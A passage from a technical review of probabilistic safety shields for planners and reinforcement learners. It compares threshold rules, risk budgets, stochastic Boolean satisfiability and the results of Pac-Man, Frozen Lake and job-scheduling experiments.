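This is the backward recursion for $W_h$ with a weighted sum in place of "for all outcomes" and a maximum in place of "there is an action". An action belongs to $\mathsf{Act}_h(s)$ exactly when $\eta_h(s,a)=1$.

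At D, l has the value 0.99 and r has 0.5. For two steps from A, l has the value 1, and r has

$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0.99=0.999.$$

A longer lookahead doesn't change these numbers, because a controller that survives D can stay safe forever.

If a program can list the states, this recursion examines the same transitions as the strict one. For the small Pac-Man grid without food, a table with a four-byte number for each action would take about 160 megabytes for one value of $h$, compared with 5 megabytes for the yes-or-no answers.

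On larger grids, Jansen and colleagues save time by analysing each ghost separately and combining the results as if collisions with different ghosts were independent. That is reasonable for a fixed sequence of Pac-Man's moves, but it can overestimate safety when several ghosts surround him, because his best escape from one may lead him into another. For example, in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end, he can always escape either ghost alone, so the combined estimate of his chance of escape is 100%, although he can't escape both.

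### Relative and absolute thresholds

The simplest rule permits only the actions with the highest value, and Chakraborty used it in his later Pac-Man experiments. If some action is certain to be safe, this rule gives the safe action set. If no action is, it permits the least dangerous ones, such as l at D. The rule still rejects r at A.

To permit small risks, a designer can set an absolute threshold $\theta$ and allow every action with

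$$\eta_h(s,a)\geq 1-\theta.$$

A relative threshold compares each action with the best one available. Chakraborty's version, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1, allows every action with

$$\eta_h(s,a)\geq\delta\,\eta_h(s).$$

Jansen and colleagues compare the risks instead. They allow an action if

$$\delta\,\bigl(1-\eta_h(s,a)\bigr)\leq 1-\eta_h(s).$$

The table applies these rules to the five-state model:

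| Rule for $h=2$ | Permitted at A | Permitted at D |
|---|---|---|
| Strict test | l | none |
| Highest probability of safety only | l | l |
| Absolute, risk at most 0.2% | l, r | none |
| Absolute, risk at most 2% | l, r | l |
| Relative to the best chance of safety, $\delta=0.95$ | l, r | l |
| Relative to the lowest risk, $\delta=0.5$ | l | l |

An absolute threshold can rule out every action, as a limit of 0.2% does at D. Könighofer and colleagues then fall back to the safest action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows every action whose probability of safety is within a small margin of the safest action's.

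Relative thresholds always permit at least one action, but they can be very strict or very lenient. If the lowest risk is zero, any positive $\delta$ excludes every action with a risk above zero, so the rule is as strict as the QBF test. If the lowest risk is 50%, $\delta=0.5$ permits even an action that is certain to cause an accident.

### Small risks add up

The value $\eta_h(s,a)$ is calculated on the assumption that the controller plays the safest replies after $a$. But a threshold still allows the controller to take another risk at the next state, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can make a violation likely.

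Heck and colleagues give an example with three steps. At each of the first two, the controller can take or avoid a 10% risk of an accident, and at the third a 10% risk is unavoidable. Suppose the total risk may be at most 20%. Taking one optional risk gives $1-0.9^2=19\%$, but taking both gives $1-0.9^3=27.1\%$. An absolute threshold of 20% at every state permits both, because the risk from each state onward is only 19% if the controller takes no later optional risk. To enforce the limit, the shield must remember whether the controller took the earlier risk.

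There is a simple bound on how fast the danger can grow if the check has no horizon. Let $m(s)$ be the lowest possible risk of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$, with $m(s)=1$ if $s$ is already unsafe. Suppose the controller always picks an action whose risk is at most $\theta$ under the best replies, or the safest action if no action meets that limit. After an action within the limit, the expected value of $m$ at the next state is at most $\theta$. After the safest action, it equals the current value. Each move therefore raises the expected value of $m$ by at most $\theta$, which gives

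$$\Pr(\text{accident within } n \text{ moves})\leq m(s_0)+n\theta.$$

A threshold that looks strict for one decision can be far too loose for a long run. To guarantee a risk below 1% over a thousand moves this way, starting from a state with $m(s_0)=0$, the designer must set $\theta$ below 0.00001.

With a finite lookahead, even this bound fails, since a one-step check permits r at A even with $\theta=0$.

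Brorholt and colleagues measured how the lookahead affected trained agents, using a threshold of 5%. In one of their environments, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. With lookaheads of up to 75 steps, the agents took the dangerous road, and 40.1% of their runs were unsafe. With lookaheads of 100 steps or more, they took the safe road and had no violations, but their average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

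In another environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the change was gradual. As the lookahead grew from 6 to 200 steps, the share of unsafe runs fell from 47.1% to 1.5% and the average reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24. In an aircraft environment whose runs last only 20 steps, about 8% of runs were unsafe at every lookahead tested, although the threshold was 5%. The shield mostly had to use its fallback, so the threshold didn't limit the risk of a whole run.

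### Why no shield can permit every safe controller

A shield that limits the total risk has a further problem, which Heck and colleagues demonstrate with a five-state model. The controller first enters one of two states, each with probability 1/2. In either state, it can choose a harmless or a fatal action, and the total risk may be at most 50%.

A controller that would choose the fatal action in only one of the two states meets the limit, but one that would choose it in both is certain to have an accident. When the controller reaches the left-hand state and picks the fatal action, the shield has no record of what it would have done in the right-hand state. If the shield blocks the action, it may interfere with an acceptable controller, but if it permits the action in both states, it also permits the controller that is certain to have an accident. Heck and colleagues prove that for every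 limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every acceptable controller alone. At a limit of zero, the strict shield does both.

One of several proposed compromises is an "optimistic" shield, which adds up the extra risk along the path so far and permits only the safest actions once the total would exceed a budget. The extra risk from each decision is the amount by which the choice raises the lowest achievable risk, multiplied by the probability of reaching that decision. In the three-step example, the budget is 10 percentage points (20% minus the unavoidable 10%). The first optional risk uses 9 points. The second would use another 8.1, so the shield blocks it.

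In the model with two branches, the same shield permits the fatal action in both states, because either one alone brings the probability of harm exactly to the 50% limit. It never interferes with an acceptable controller, but it doesn't always enforce the limit. The "pessimistic" shield calculates as if the controller took the most dangerous action on every other branch. It always enforces the limit, but in this model it blocks both fatal actions.

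Between these extremes are "saturated" shields, which enforce the limit and can't permit any further controller without breaking it. In the two-branch model, one such shield permits the fatal action only on the left and another only on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly. Instead, they start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and go through a log of the controller's decisions. They permit a decision if the worst controller that the enlarged shield allows still meets the limit. Every shield this produces is safe, but the result depends on the order of the decisions, since permitting the fatal action on the left rules it out on the right.

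The log can also grow while the controller is running. The shield then blocks a new risky choice the first time and may permit it in the next run. The shield can't update during a run, because it might then permit the fatal action on whichever side chance leads to, left or right, which would make an accident certain.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor, a power management problem and two drone delivery tasks. The table shows what share of a reward-seeking agent's choices each shield permitted when the risk limit was 20%. The "fixed margin" shield permits any action whose risk is at most a set amount above the lowest:

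| Model | Risk without a shield | Strict | Fixed margin | Built during runs | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% | 73.5% | 93.6% | 96.8% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | about 100%, over the limit | 87.0% | 90.8% |
| Drone, small grid | 24.0% | 20.7% | about 100%, over the limit | 53.8% | 65.6% |
| Drone, large grid | 91.2% | 16.0% | 91.5% | 73.3% | 74.3% |

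The drawback of the strict test is clearest in the corridor, where the agent already met the limit without a shield but the strict shield blocked 98% of its choices. The benefit of a probability bound was much smaller for an agent that acted at random on the large drone grid, where the shield built from a log raised the share of permitted choices only from 76.2% to 76.6%. In all four models, a completely safe strategy exists from the start, so a threshold relative to the lowest risk permitted no more than the strict test.

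The shields were fast enough. The strict shield answered 2,200 to 2,900 queries per second, and the one built during runs answered 700 to 1,800, including the time for simulating the models. Most of the shields built from a log needed about 40,000 construction steps to become nearly as permissive as they would get. However, the largest model had only 87,000 states, and all these shields need the lowest achievable risk for every state. Computing those risks took less than a second here but would be the main obstacle on a large Pac-Man grid.

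### Carrying a risk budget in the state

The total risk is easier to control if the controller declares in advance how it will divide the budget between branches. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number $q$ to each state, the highest risk that the controller may still take from there. Along with each action $a$, the controller chooses a new level $q'(s')$ for every possible next state. These levels must satisfy

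$$\sum_{s'}P(s,a)(s')\,q'(s')\leq q\qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s')\geq m(s').$$

The left-hand condition keeps the average risk level over the outcomes within the controller's budget. The right-hand condition prevents the controller from setting a level lower than any strategy can achieve. (The full method also covers random mixtures of actions.) In the two-branch model with a 50% budget, the levels on the two branches can add up to at most 1. The controller therefore can't keep the fatal action available in both states, and the shield no longer needs an assumption about what the controller would have done on the other branch.

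In the five-state model, suppose the controller starts at A with a budget of 1%. The lowest achievable risk is 1% at D and zero at A, B and C. The controller can play r and assign a level of 1% to both C and D, since $0.9\times 0.01+0.1\times 0.01=0.01$. If it lands in C, it can return to A with its 1% budget and play r again. If it lands in D, it has to play l, which uses the whole budget. If it survives, it returns to A with a level of zero and can never play r there again. The total risk over an infinite run is therefore at most 1%, whereas under a threshold that permits r on every visit, the total risk can approach 100%.

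Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every strategy based on the current state and its level keeps the total risk within the original budget, both during and after training. In practice, they replace $m$ with an estimate that is never too low. Ordinary value iteration, the usual method for computing such risks, approaches the true risk from below, so stopping it early could underestimate the risk and allow strategies that exceed the budget.

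Adding a risk budget to the state makes the planning problem larger, because the same position can now occur with any budget between its lowest achievable risk and 1. The method also needs an estimate of the lowest achievable risk for every state. A tree search that looks only ten steps ahead can't guarantee the bound for the whole game just by adding a budget to its current state.

### Replacing "for all" with a random quantifier

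If the model is too large for a table, a solver can work with a formula that includes the probabilities. Stochastic Boolean satisfiability, or SSAT, replaces the universal quantifier with a random one, written $\mathsf{R}^p u$, which means that $u$ is true with probability $p$. The formula has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. It is evaluated from the innermost quantifier outwards. "There exists" gives the larger of the values for its two cases, and the random quantifier gives their average, weighted by probability. *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2019) traces the idea to Christos Papadimitriou, who described such problems as "games against nature" in 1985. Littman, Majercik and Pitassi later developed algorithms for them.

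For action r at A, the prefix becomes

$$\mathsf{R}^{0.1}u_1\ \exists b_1,c_1,a_1\ \mathsf{R}^{0.01}u_2\ \mathsf{R}^{0.5}v_2\ \exists x_2.$$

The chance bit $u_1$ sends the controller to D when true and to C when false. At D, $u_2$ determines the outcome of l, and $v_2$ determines the outcome of r. The earlier QBF used one bit for both because only the possible outcomes mattered, but here l and r each need their own outcome probabilities. The formula's value is 0.999, which matches the result of the recursion.

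A random ghost with three legal moves also needs a more careful encoding, because letting two bit patterns stand for the same move would now change the result. One solution is to have the ghost take the first move if a bit that is true with probability 1/3 is true, and otherwise use a fair bit to choose between the other two.

Deciding whether the value reaches a given threshold is PSPACE-complete, like deciding a QBF. Chen, Huang and Jiang say in *A Sharp Leap from Quantified Boolean Formula to Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability Solving* that it tends to be harder in practice, because solvers have to count satisfying assignments. A QBF solver can reject r as soon as it finds that chance can force an accident through D. An SSAT solver also has to calculate how likely that is and add the probabilities of all the other ways to fail. If it only has to decide whether the risk is within a threshold,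 it can stop once the total probability of the failures it has found exceeds the permitted risk.

SSAT solvers have also had less attention. *Solving Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability under Random-Exist Quantification* (Lee, Wang and Jiang, 2017) deals only with formulas that have a random block followed by an existential one, which covers a one-step lookahead in a safety check with a fixed first action. In 2021, Chen and colleagues still found few solvers that accept any number of blocks, and they adapted a QBF method to build a new one. The solver in Fan and Jiang's *SharpSSAT* (2023) also returns functions that compute the existential variables. In a safety check, these functions give the controller a strategy that achieves the calculated probability.

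Researchers have also applied SSAT to systems with continuous quantities, such as speed or temperature. *Generalized Craig Interpolation for Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability Problems* (2012) uses it to analyse how likely a system is to reach given states. *Solving Stochastic Constraints by Oracle-based Gradient Descent and Interval Arithmetic* (2026) handles continuous formulas in which all the choices come before all the random events. Such formulas fix the whole plan in advance, so they can't represent a controller that reacts to what the ghosts do. The 2026 paper reports that the only earlier tool known for these problems is no longer available.

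For Pac-Man, the published solver results don't show whether SSAT would be fast enough to run during a tree search.

### Knowing the outcomes but not their probabilities

A major advantage of the strict test over all these methods is that it needs only the support, the set of moves a ghost might make, so it gives the same result for random and directional ghosts. The result of a threshold test can depend on the probabilities the designer assumes. Suppose a move is fatal only if a ghost at a three-way crossing makes one particular turn away from Pac-Man. A 5% threshold permits the move if the designer assumes a directional ghost, but the risk is 33% if the ghost actually moves at random.

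Estimating probabilities can take a lot of data. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from recorded runs. They calculate an interval for each transition probability and then assume the worst values within these intervals. With $N$ observations of an action in a given state, each interval extends from the estimate by

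$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

in both directions, where $\delta_T$ is the permitted chance that the interval misses the true value. For a margin of one percentage point and $\delta_T=0.001$, this takes about 38,000 observations of a single action in a single state. Tighter statistical methods exist, but rare accidents always take many observations to measure.

Brorholt and colleagues collect the data while the agent is learning, so safety conflicts with exploration. A cautious shield blocks actions it has little data on, so the agent never gathers the data that might show they are safe. In two of their five environments, agents that explored only permitted actions missed better routes. To gather this data, their agent picks a random action 5% of the time, ignoring the shield, so learning the probabilities can cause some of the accidents the shield is meant to prevent.

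Both methods assume that the designer already knows which transitions are possible, and they give each one a probability above zero even if it has never occurred in the data. The strict test requires only this knowledge of which transitions are possible, so a designer who has it can compute the safe action set before collecting any data.

But the strict test depends heavily on the support being complete. If the model leaves out the transition from A to D, the test accepts r at A for every lookahead depth, and the probabilistic rules wrongly accept it too. Data alone can't rule out a missing outcome. If something hasn't happened in 1,000 independent trials, its probability could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. The designer needs another reason to consider the outcome impossible, such as the rules of a game or the physical limits of a machine.

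Adding outcomes as a precaution can also rule out too many actions. If a robot's position error follows a normal distribution, errors of every size have positive probability density. A strict test that counts them all may reject every action, even though the large errors add very little to the probability of harm. In such a system, a limit on the total risk is the better rule, provided the probabilities are reliable and the shield keeps track of the risk already taken.

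In Pac-Man, the rules of the game give the support exactly, but the ghosts' habits may be uncertain, so it makes sense to use the safe action set whenever it isn't empty and the action with the highest estimated probability of safety otherwise. This fallback can work with rough estimates, because they only have to rank the actions correctly. At D, the controller would still choose l if the true risk of l were 20% instead of 1%, as long as the estimated risk of l were lower than that of r.

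## What did the experiments show?

The safe action set guarantees a few accident-free steps. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues tested in one game, Pac-Man, whether the QBF check also helps a player win. They tested the check both alone and combined with the simulation advice, which keeps only sampled continuations without a collision.

### The 2020 Pac-Man study

Pac-Man had to eat 25 pills while avoiding four ghosts. On the small grid (9 by 21 squares), either all four ghosts moved at random, or three did and the fourth was directional. On the large grid (27 by 28), all four moved at random.

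Each search looked $H=10$ steps ahead, with 100 iterations and 100 samples at every new node. The QBF check covered $h=3$ steps, and UniGen sampled the continuations for the simulation advice. Each program played 100 games per setting, and a game that reached 300 steps counted as a draw. For comparison, human players also controlled Pac-Man. They could slow the game down, so their reaction speed mattered less.

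| Grid and ghosts | Player | Wins | Losses | Draws | Pills eaten | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 4 random | Plain search | 17% | 59% | 24% | 16.7 | −215 |
| | QBF selection advice | 25% | 54% | 21% | 17.8 | −146 |
| | SAT simulation advice | 71% | 29% | 0% | 22.1 | 292 |
| | Both | 85% | 15% | 0% | 23.4 | 469 |
| | Humans | 44% | 56% | 0% | 18.9 | 58 |
| Small, 3 random and 1 directional | Plain search | 11% | 85% | 4% | 14.9 | −340 |
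| | QBF selection advice | 16% | 82% | 2% | 15.3 | −291 |
| | SAT simulation advice | 27% | 70% | 3% | 17.1 | −147 |
| | Both | 33% | 66% | 1% | 17.8 | −92 |
| | Humans | 24% | 76% | 0% | 15.1 | −166 |
| Large, 4 random | Plain search | 1% | 10% | 89% | 14.9 | −183 |
| | Both | 95% | 5% | 0% | 24.1 | 517 |

Each step subtracts one point from the score, so the average length of a game can be calculated from the other columns. Against four random ghosts on the small grid, games lasted about 172 steps on average for plain search, 115 for search with both kinds of advice and 71 for the humans. The humans ate pills faster than the best program, but ghosts caught them far more often.

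### How much did the QBF check add?

Most of the improvement came from the simulation advice. Against four random ghosts, the advice alone raised the win rate by 54 percentage points, while the QBF check alone raised it by 8. Adding the check to the advice raised it by another 14 points.

With only 100 games per setting, luck could produce differences of this size. For two win rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference is

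$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{100}}.$$

Differences of less than about two standard errors are weak evidence of a real effect. The small grid allows four comparisons with and without the QBF check:

| Ghosts | Simulation advice | Wins without QBF | Wins with QBF | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 random | no | 17% | 25% | 1.4 |
| 4 random | yes | 71% | 85% | 2.4 |
| 3 random, 1 directional | no | 11% | 16% | 1.0 |
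| 3 random, 1 directional | yes | 27% | 33% | 0.9 |

Only one of the four differences is convincing by itself, but all four are gains. The average gain is about 8 points (95% interval roughly 3 to 14), or 2.9 standard errors, so the check probably helps.

A larger experiment would have taken a long time. For an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 17% to 25%, each program would have needed to play about 400 games. Plain search took 200 seconds per move, so a game of average length lasted more than nine hours.

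More surprisingly, Pac-Man still lost 54 of 100 games with the QBF advice alone, even though the check exists to prevent collisions. An action that passes a three-step check can't cause a collision on the next step. If the formula and the solver were correct, all 54 losses, and the 15 losses with both kinds of advice, happened on moves where the safe action set was empty and the planner had fallen back to allowing every action. Pac-Man had already walked into traps that took more than three steps to close.

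Busatto-Gaston and colleagues report no run on the large grid with the QBF advice alone, so the results there show little about the QBF check. Plain search lost only 10 games and drew 89, so its main problem was failing to eat all the pills within 300 steps. The drop from 10 losses to 5 could easily be luck. Most of the rise from 1% to 95% wins probably came from the simulation advice, which had eliminated draws against random ghosts on the small grid, while the QBF advice alone had barely reduced them.

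### Time per move

The search with both kinds of advice took roughly ten minutes per move, about three times as long as plain search. To make the comparison fairer, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues gave plain search the same amount of time, which let it build about three times as many nodes. Plain search then won 26% of its games on the small grid with random ghosts, compared with 85% for the search with both kinds of advice.

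But 26% is close to the 25% achieved with QBF advice alone. The study doesn't report a separate time for that version, so it's unclear whether extra computing time is better spent on the solver or on a larger plain search.

With fewer iterations and samples, the search with both kinds of advice took 5 seconds per move on a standard laptop and still won 76% of its games. That is too slow for an arcade game, but the program was a Python prototype, and Busatto-Gaston and colleagues thought that better code and parallel computation could make it run in real time.

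### A deeper check at the root

For his 2022 thesis, Chakraborty repeated the experiment on the small grid with random ghosts, using the eight-step Storm check as selection advice. The planner applied this advice only at the root, where it kept the actions with the best chance of survival. He also had Pac-Man choose moves at random, with and without the advice.

| Player | Wins | Losses | Draws | Pills eaten |
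|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 8% | 87% | 5% | 12.9 |
| Selection advice | 36% | 25% | 39% | 20.1 |
| Simulation advice | 55% | 44% | 1% | 19.6 |
| Both | 90% | 9% | 1% | 24.4 |
| Random moves | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.4 |
| Random moves with selection advice | 5% | 30% | 65% | 15.6 |

These gains are too large to be due to chance. The selection advice alone raised the win rate by 28 points, or about five standard errors, and cut the loss rate from 87% to 25%. Adding it to the simulation advice raised the win rate by another 35 points.

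The advice's effect on safety is clearest in the number of losses per 1,000 moves. The advice reduced this number from about 46 to 1.2 for random play and from 7.4 to 1.1 for the tree search. With the advice, Pac-Man therefore died about equally often per move under either method. In the 2020 experiment, the QBF advice reduced losses only from 3.4 to 3.0 per 1,000 moves.

With the selection advice, 39% of the tree search's games and 65% of the random player's ended in draws because Pac-Man avoided the ghosts but didn't eat all the pills in time. The simulation advice helped the tree search choose productive moves among the safe ones.

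It is tempting to conclude that a deep probabilistic check beats a shallow QBF check, but almost everything else changed too:

| Setting | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations per move | 100 | 40 |
| Samples per new node | 100 | 20 |
| Selection rule | certain safety | highest probability of safety |
| Lookahead depth | 3 | 8 |
| Nodes checked | every node where the search chooses an action | root only |
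| When no action is certainly safe | allow all actions | allow the least dangerous |
| Sampling method | UniGen | rejection, which was faster |

The smaller search was also weaker without the selection advice, so the advice had more mistakes to prevent. The best win rates, 85% and 90%, differ by only about one standard error.

The greater depth and the better fallback probably both mattered, since every loss under the QBF advice happened on a move with an empty safe action set. These results can't separate the two effects. They also can't show how a QBF check would perform at depth 8 or the Storm rule at depth 3.

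### Training a network to imitate the check

Even when used only at the root, the Storm check nearly doubled the time per move, from 9 to 17.4 seconds. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict the survival probabilities that Storm would calculate. The network takes the grid as seven layers: one for the walls, one for the pills, one for Pac-Man's position and four for the ghosts, one for each direction of travel.

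Random training positions may include too few of the situations that decide a game. To find more of them, the study used a method called sharp DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). In each round, the current network plays 4,000 games of up to 300 steps. Storm calculates the correct values for the positions that come up, and the program adds a position to the training data if the network's prediction for any action was off by at least 0.2. It then retrains the network.

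To test the network by itself, Chakraborty and colleagues used it to choose Pac-Man's moves without a tree search. He survived 9% of games in the first round and 58% in the fifth, compared with 70% when they used Storm's values to choose the moves. With a network trained on the same number of random positions, he survived only 18% of games.

They then used the network as selection advice. All the versions in this table also use simulation advice, including the one without any selection advice:

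| Selection advice | Wins | Losses | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% | 9.0 s |
| Storm at the root | 90% | 9% | 17.4 s |
| Network at the root | 71% | 29% | 9.6 s |
| Network at every node | 87% | 13% | 9.8 s |

At the root, the network was clearly worse than Storm. But it takes 3 milliseconds to answer instead of 8 seconds, so the planner can query it at every node. That brought the win rate to 87%, and 100 games are too few to distinguish this from 90%.

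Generating the data and training the networks took 250 processor cores 36 hours, or 9,000 core-hours. By the study's estimate, using the network saves that much computing time after about 4 million calls, or roughly 40,000 games of Pac-Man. Training therefore makes sense for a game that runs constantly on the same grid, but not for a few hundred games.

Using the network also removes the safety guarantee. The planner allowed every action whose predicted value was at least 90% of the best action's, so it could choose a riskier action even when the predictions were perfect and a certainly safe action existed. The predictions also contained errors, and training didn't correct those below 0.2. A designer who needs a guarantee could use the network inside the tree and run an exact check at the root, since only the root's actions can be played next.

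Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a network to imitate the whole planner, including its search. The network won 64% of its games with almost no computation during play. As with the advice, the choice of training positions was crucial. A network trained on the same number of random positions won only 15% of its games.

### Exact and approximate teachers in Frozen Lake

The network that imitated the whole Pac-Man planner was trained on imperfect decisions, because tree search only approximates the best strategy. To measure how much the quality of the training decisions matters, Chakraborty and colleagues used Frozen Lake, a game small enough for Storm to solve exactly.

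A robot has to cross a slippery 10 by 10 grid to reach a target without falling into a hole. If the squares on both sides are open, it moves in the intended direction with probability 10/12 and slips to each side with probability 1/12. Storm calculated a strategy with the highest possible chance of reaching the target and, among such strategies, the shortest expected route. A strict safety check would suit this game badly, because the robot risks slipping into a hole whenever it steps past an adjacent one.

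The study generated 1,000 random layouts and played 100 games on each:

| Player | Wins |
|---|---|
| Exact strategy from Storm | 93% |
| Network trained on the exact strategy | 81% |
| Tree search | 77% |
| Network trained on the tree search | 69% |

The network that imitated the exact teacher did 12 points worse than its teacher, and the network that imitated the tree search did 8 points worse than the search. The network trained on the exact teacher still beat the tree search, although it did no planning during the game.

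The study warns against judging such a network by how often it agrees with its teacher. A network that copies the right action in every state but one can still steer the robot into a hole if the robot often passes through that state. The researchers therefore simulated whole games and averaged the results. If rewards lie between $a$ and $b$, their bound ensures that the average of $n$ games is within $\epsilon$ of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

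$$n\geq\frac{(b-a)^2}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For a win rate based on 100 games, this bound gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence. The bound is conservative, but it is useful to keep in mind when reading the Pac-Man tables.

### Scheduling with hard deadlines

*Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) applied the same kind of search to job scheduling, where a safety failure is a missed deadline. At each clock tick, a scheduler picks one job to run on a single processor. "Hard" jobs must always finish before their deadlines. "Soft" jobs may miss theirs at a penalty, and the goal is to keep the average penalty low.

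The scheduler is given the possible running times and gaps between arrivals, but it has to learn their probabilities. Safety depends only on which values are possible, so a synthesis tool can compute the safe region before learning starts. This region is the winning region for the hard deadlines, and the selection advice permits the actions that keep the scheduler inside it. The study assumes that all hard deadlines can be met from the start, so the scheduler always has a safe action and needs no fallback.

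Safety can get in the way of learning, however. In one example, a hard job arrives every four ticks and takes two ticks, with a deadline two ticks after its arrival. It must therefore run immediately. A soft job arrives every three ticks, takes one or two ticks, and also has to finish within two ticks of its arrival. If the first jobs of both kinds arrive at tick 0, the free time for soft jobs follows a 12-tick pattern:

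| Soft job arrives at tick | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free ticks before its deadline | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Only the job at tick 6 is certain to finish. The jobs at ticks 3 and 9 finish only if they are short, so a scheduler that counted all completed jobs would overestimate how often soft jobs take one tick. It can avoid this bias by learning only from jobs that are certain to finish. The scheduling study proves that if such a job exists for every soft task, the scheduler can learn all the probabilities to any desired accuracy, with high probability, without ever missing a hard deadline. But it may have to wait a very long time for enough of these jobs.

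In the tests, the planner searched 30 steps ahead, built 500 nodes per decision and sampled 100 continuations at each. Chakraborty reports results for two kinds of safe advice. One uses the precomputed safe region. The other follows the "earliest deadline first" rule, which always runs the hard job with the nearest deadline and runs soft jobs only when no hard job is waiting. This rule is safe and easy to compute, but it can make a soft job miss its deadline even when the hard job could have waited.

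He compared both with a search that had no advice, only a very large penalty for missing a hard deadline, and with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns the long-term value of each action by trial and error. The table shows average costs, so lower is better:

| Hard and soft tasks | States | Search, penalty only | Search, safe region | Search, earliest deadline | Q-learning, safe region |
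|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $10^4$ | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 2 and 1 | $10^4$ | 0.92 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 2 and 5 | $10^{10}$ | 3.44 | 1.93 | 2.14 | 2.39 |
| 3 and 6 | $10^{14}$ | 4.17 | 2.88 | 2.97 | 3.42 |
| 2 and 10 | $10^{22}$ | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.42 |
| 4 and 12 | $10^{30}$ | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.68 |

The search with only a penalty missed no hard deadlines in these runs, but its costs were much higher than those of the search with advice. The advice therefore also improved the schedule for soft jobs, probably because the search no longer used its limited samples on plans that miss hard deadlines. Q-learning with only a penalty was less reliable and missed a hard deadline in six of the eight systems with hard deadlines.

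The simple deadline rule did almost as well as the safe region in the larger systems. Chakraborty recommends it when there are many hard tasks and computing the region takes too much computation. Each figure in the table is an average over only 600 steps, so a difference as small as 1.2 versus 1.3 may be due to chance. The search also needed one to four minutes per decision, which is far too long for a real processor, while a trained Q-learning network can produce a decision almost immediately.

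### QBF and shields since 2020

Neither the 2022 rerun nor the neural network study used a QBF solver for its selection advice. Chakraborty tried to generate SAT and QBF formulas automatically by first translating a model's description into a circuit of "and" gates and inverters, but the circuits were too big to process. No later published planner or shield seems to query a QBF solver while it is running.

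QBF has found a use in shield design, however. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, use it to explain why no shield can satisfy a given set of rules. In their example, the environment picks an integer $x$ at each step, and the shield answers with an integer $y$ under two rules:

- if $x<2$, then $y$ must be greater than 1 at the next step;
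- if $x\geq 2$, then $y$ must be less than $x$ at the same step.

Each rule looks harmless, but the environment can play 1 and then 2. At the second step, the shield needs an integer greater than 1 and less than 2. To find such a plan, the method copies the rules for $k$ steps and looks for moves by the environment that break them whatever the shield does:

$$\exists x_0,\dots,x_{k-1}\,\forall y_0,\dots,y_{k-1}:\ \text{some rule is broken}.$$

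The method starts with $k=1$ and increases $k$ until the formula is true. Before using a QBF solver, it replaces comparisons such as $x<2$ with Boolean variables and adds clauses that specify which combinations of their values are possible.

This formula has only one quantifier alternation, because the environment fixes all its moves in advance. Sometimes it can win only by reacting to the shield, and the formula then has to alternate at every step:

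$$\exists x_0\,\forall y_0\,\exists x_1\,\forall y_1\cdots:\ \text{some rule is broken}.$$

Rodríguez and colleagues prove that if no shield can satisfy a set of safety rules, this alternating formula is true for some $k$. The formula has the same structure as the opponent's plan against an unsafe action in Pac-Man. But the designer needs the answer only once, before building the shield, so the solver doesn't have to find an answer during play.
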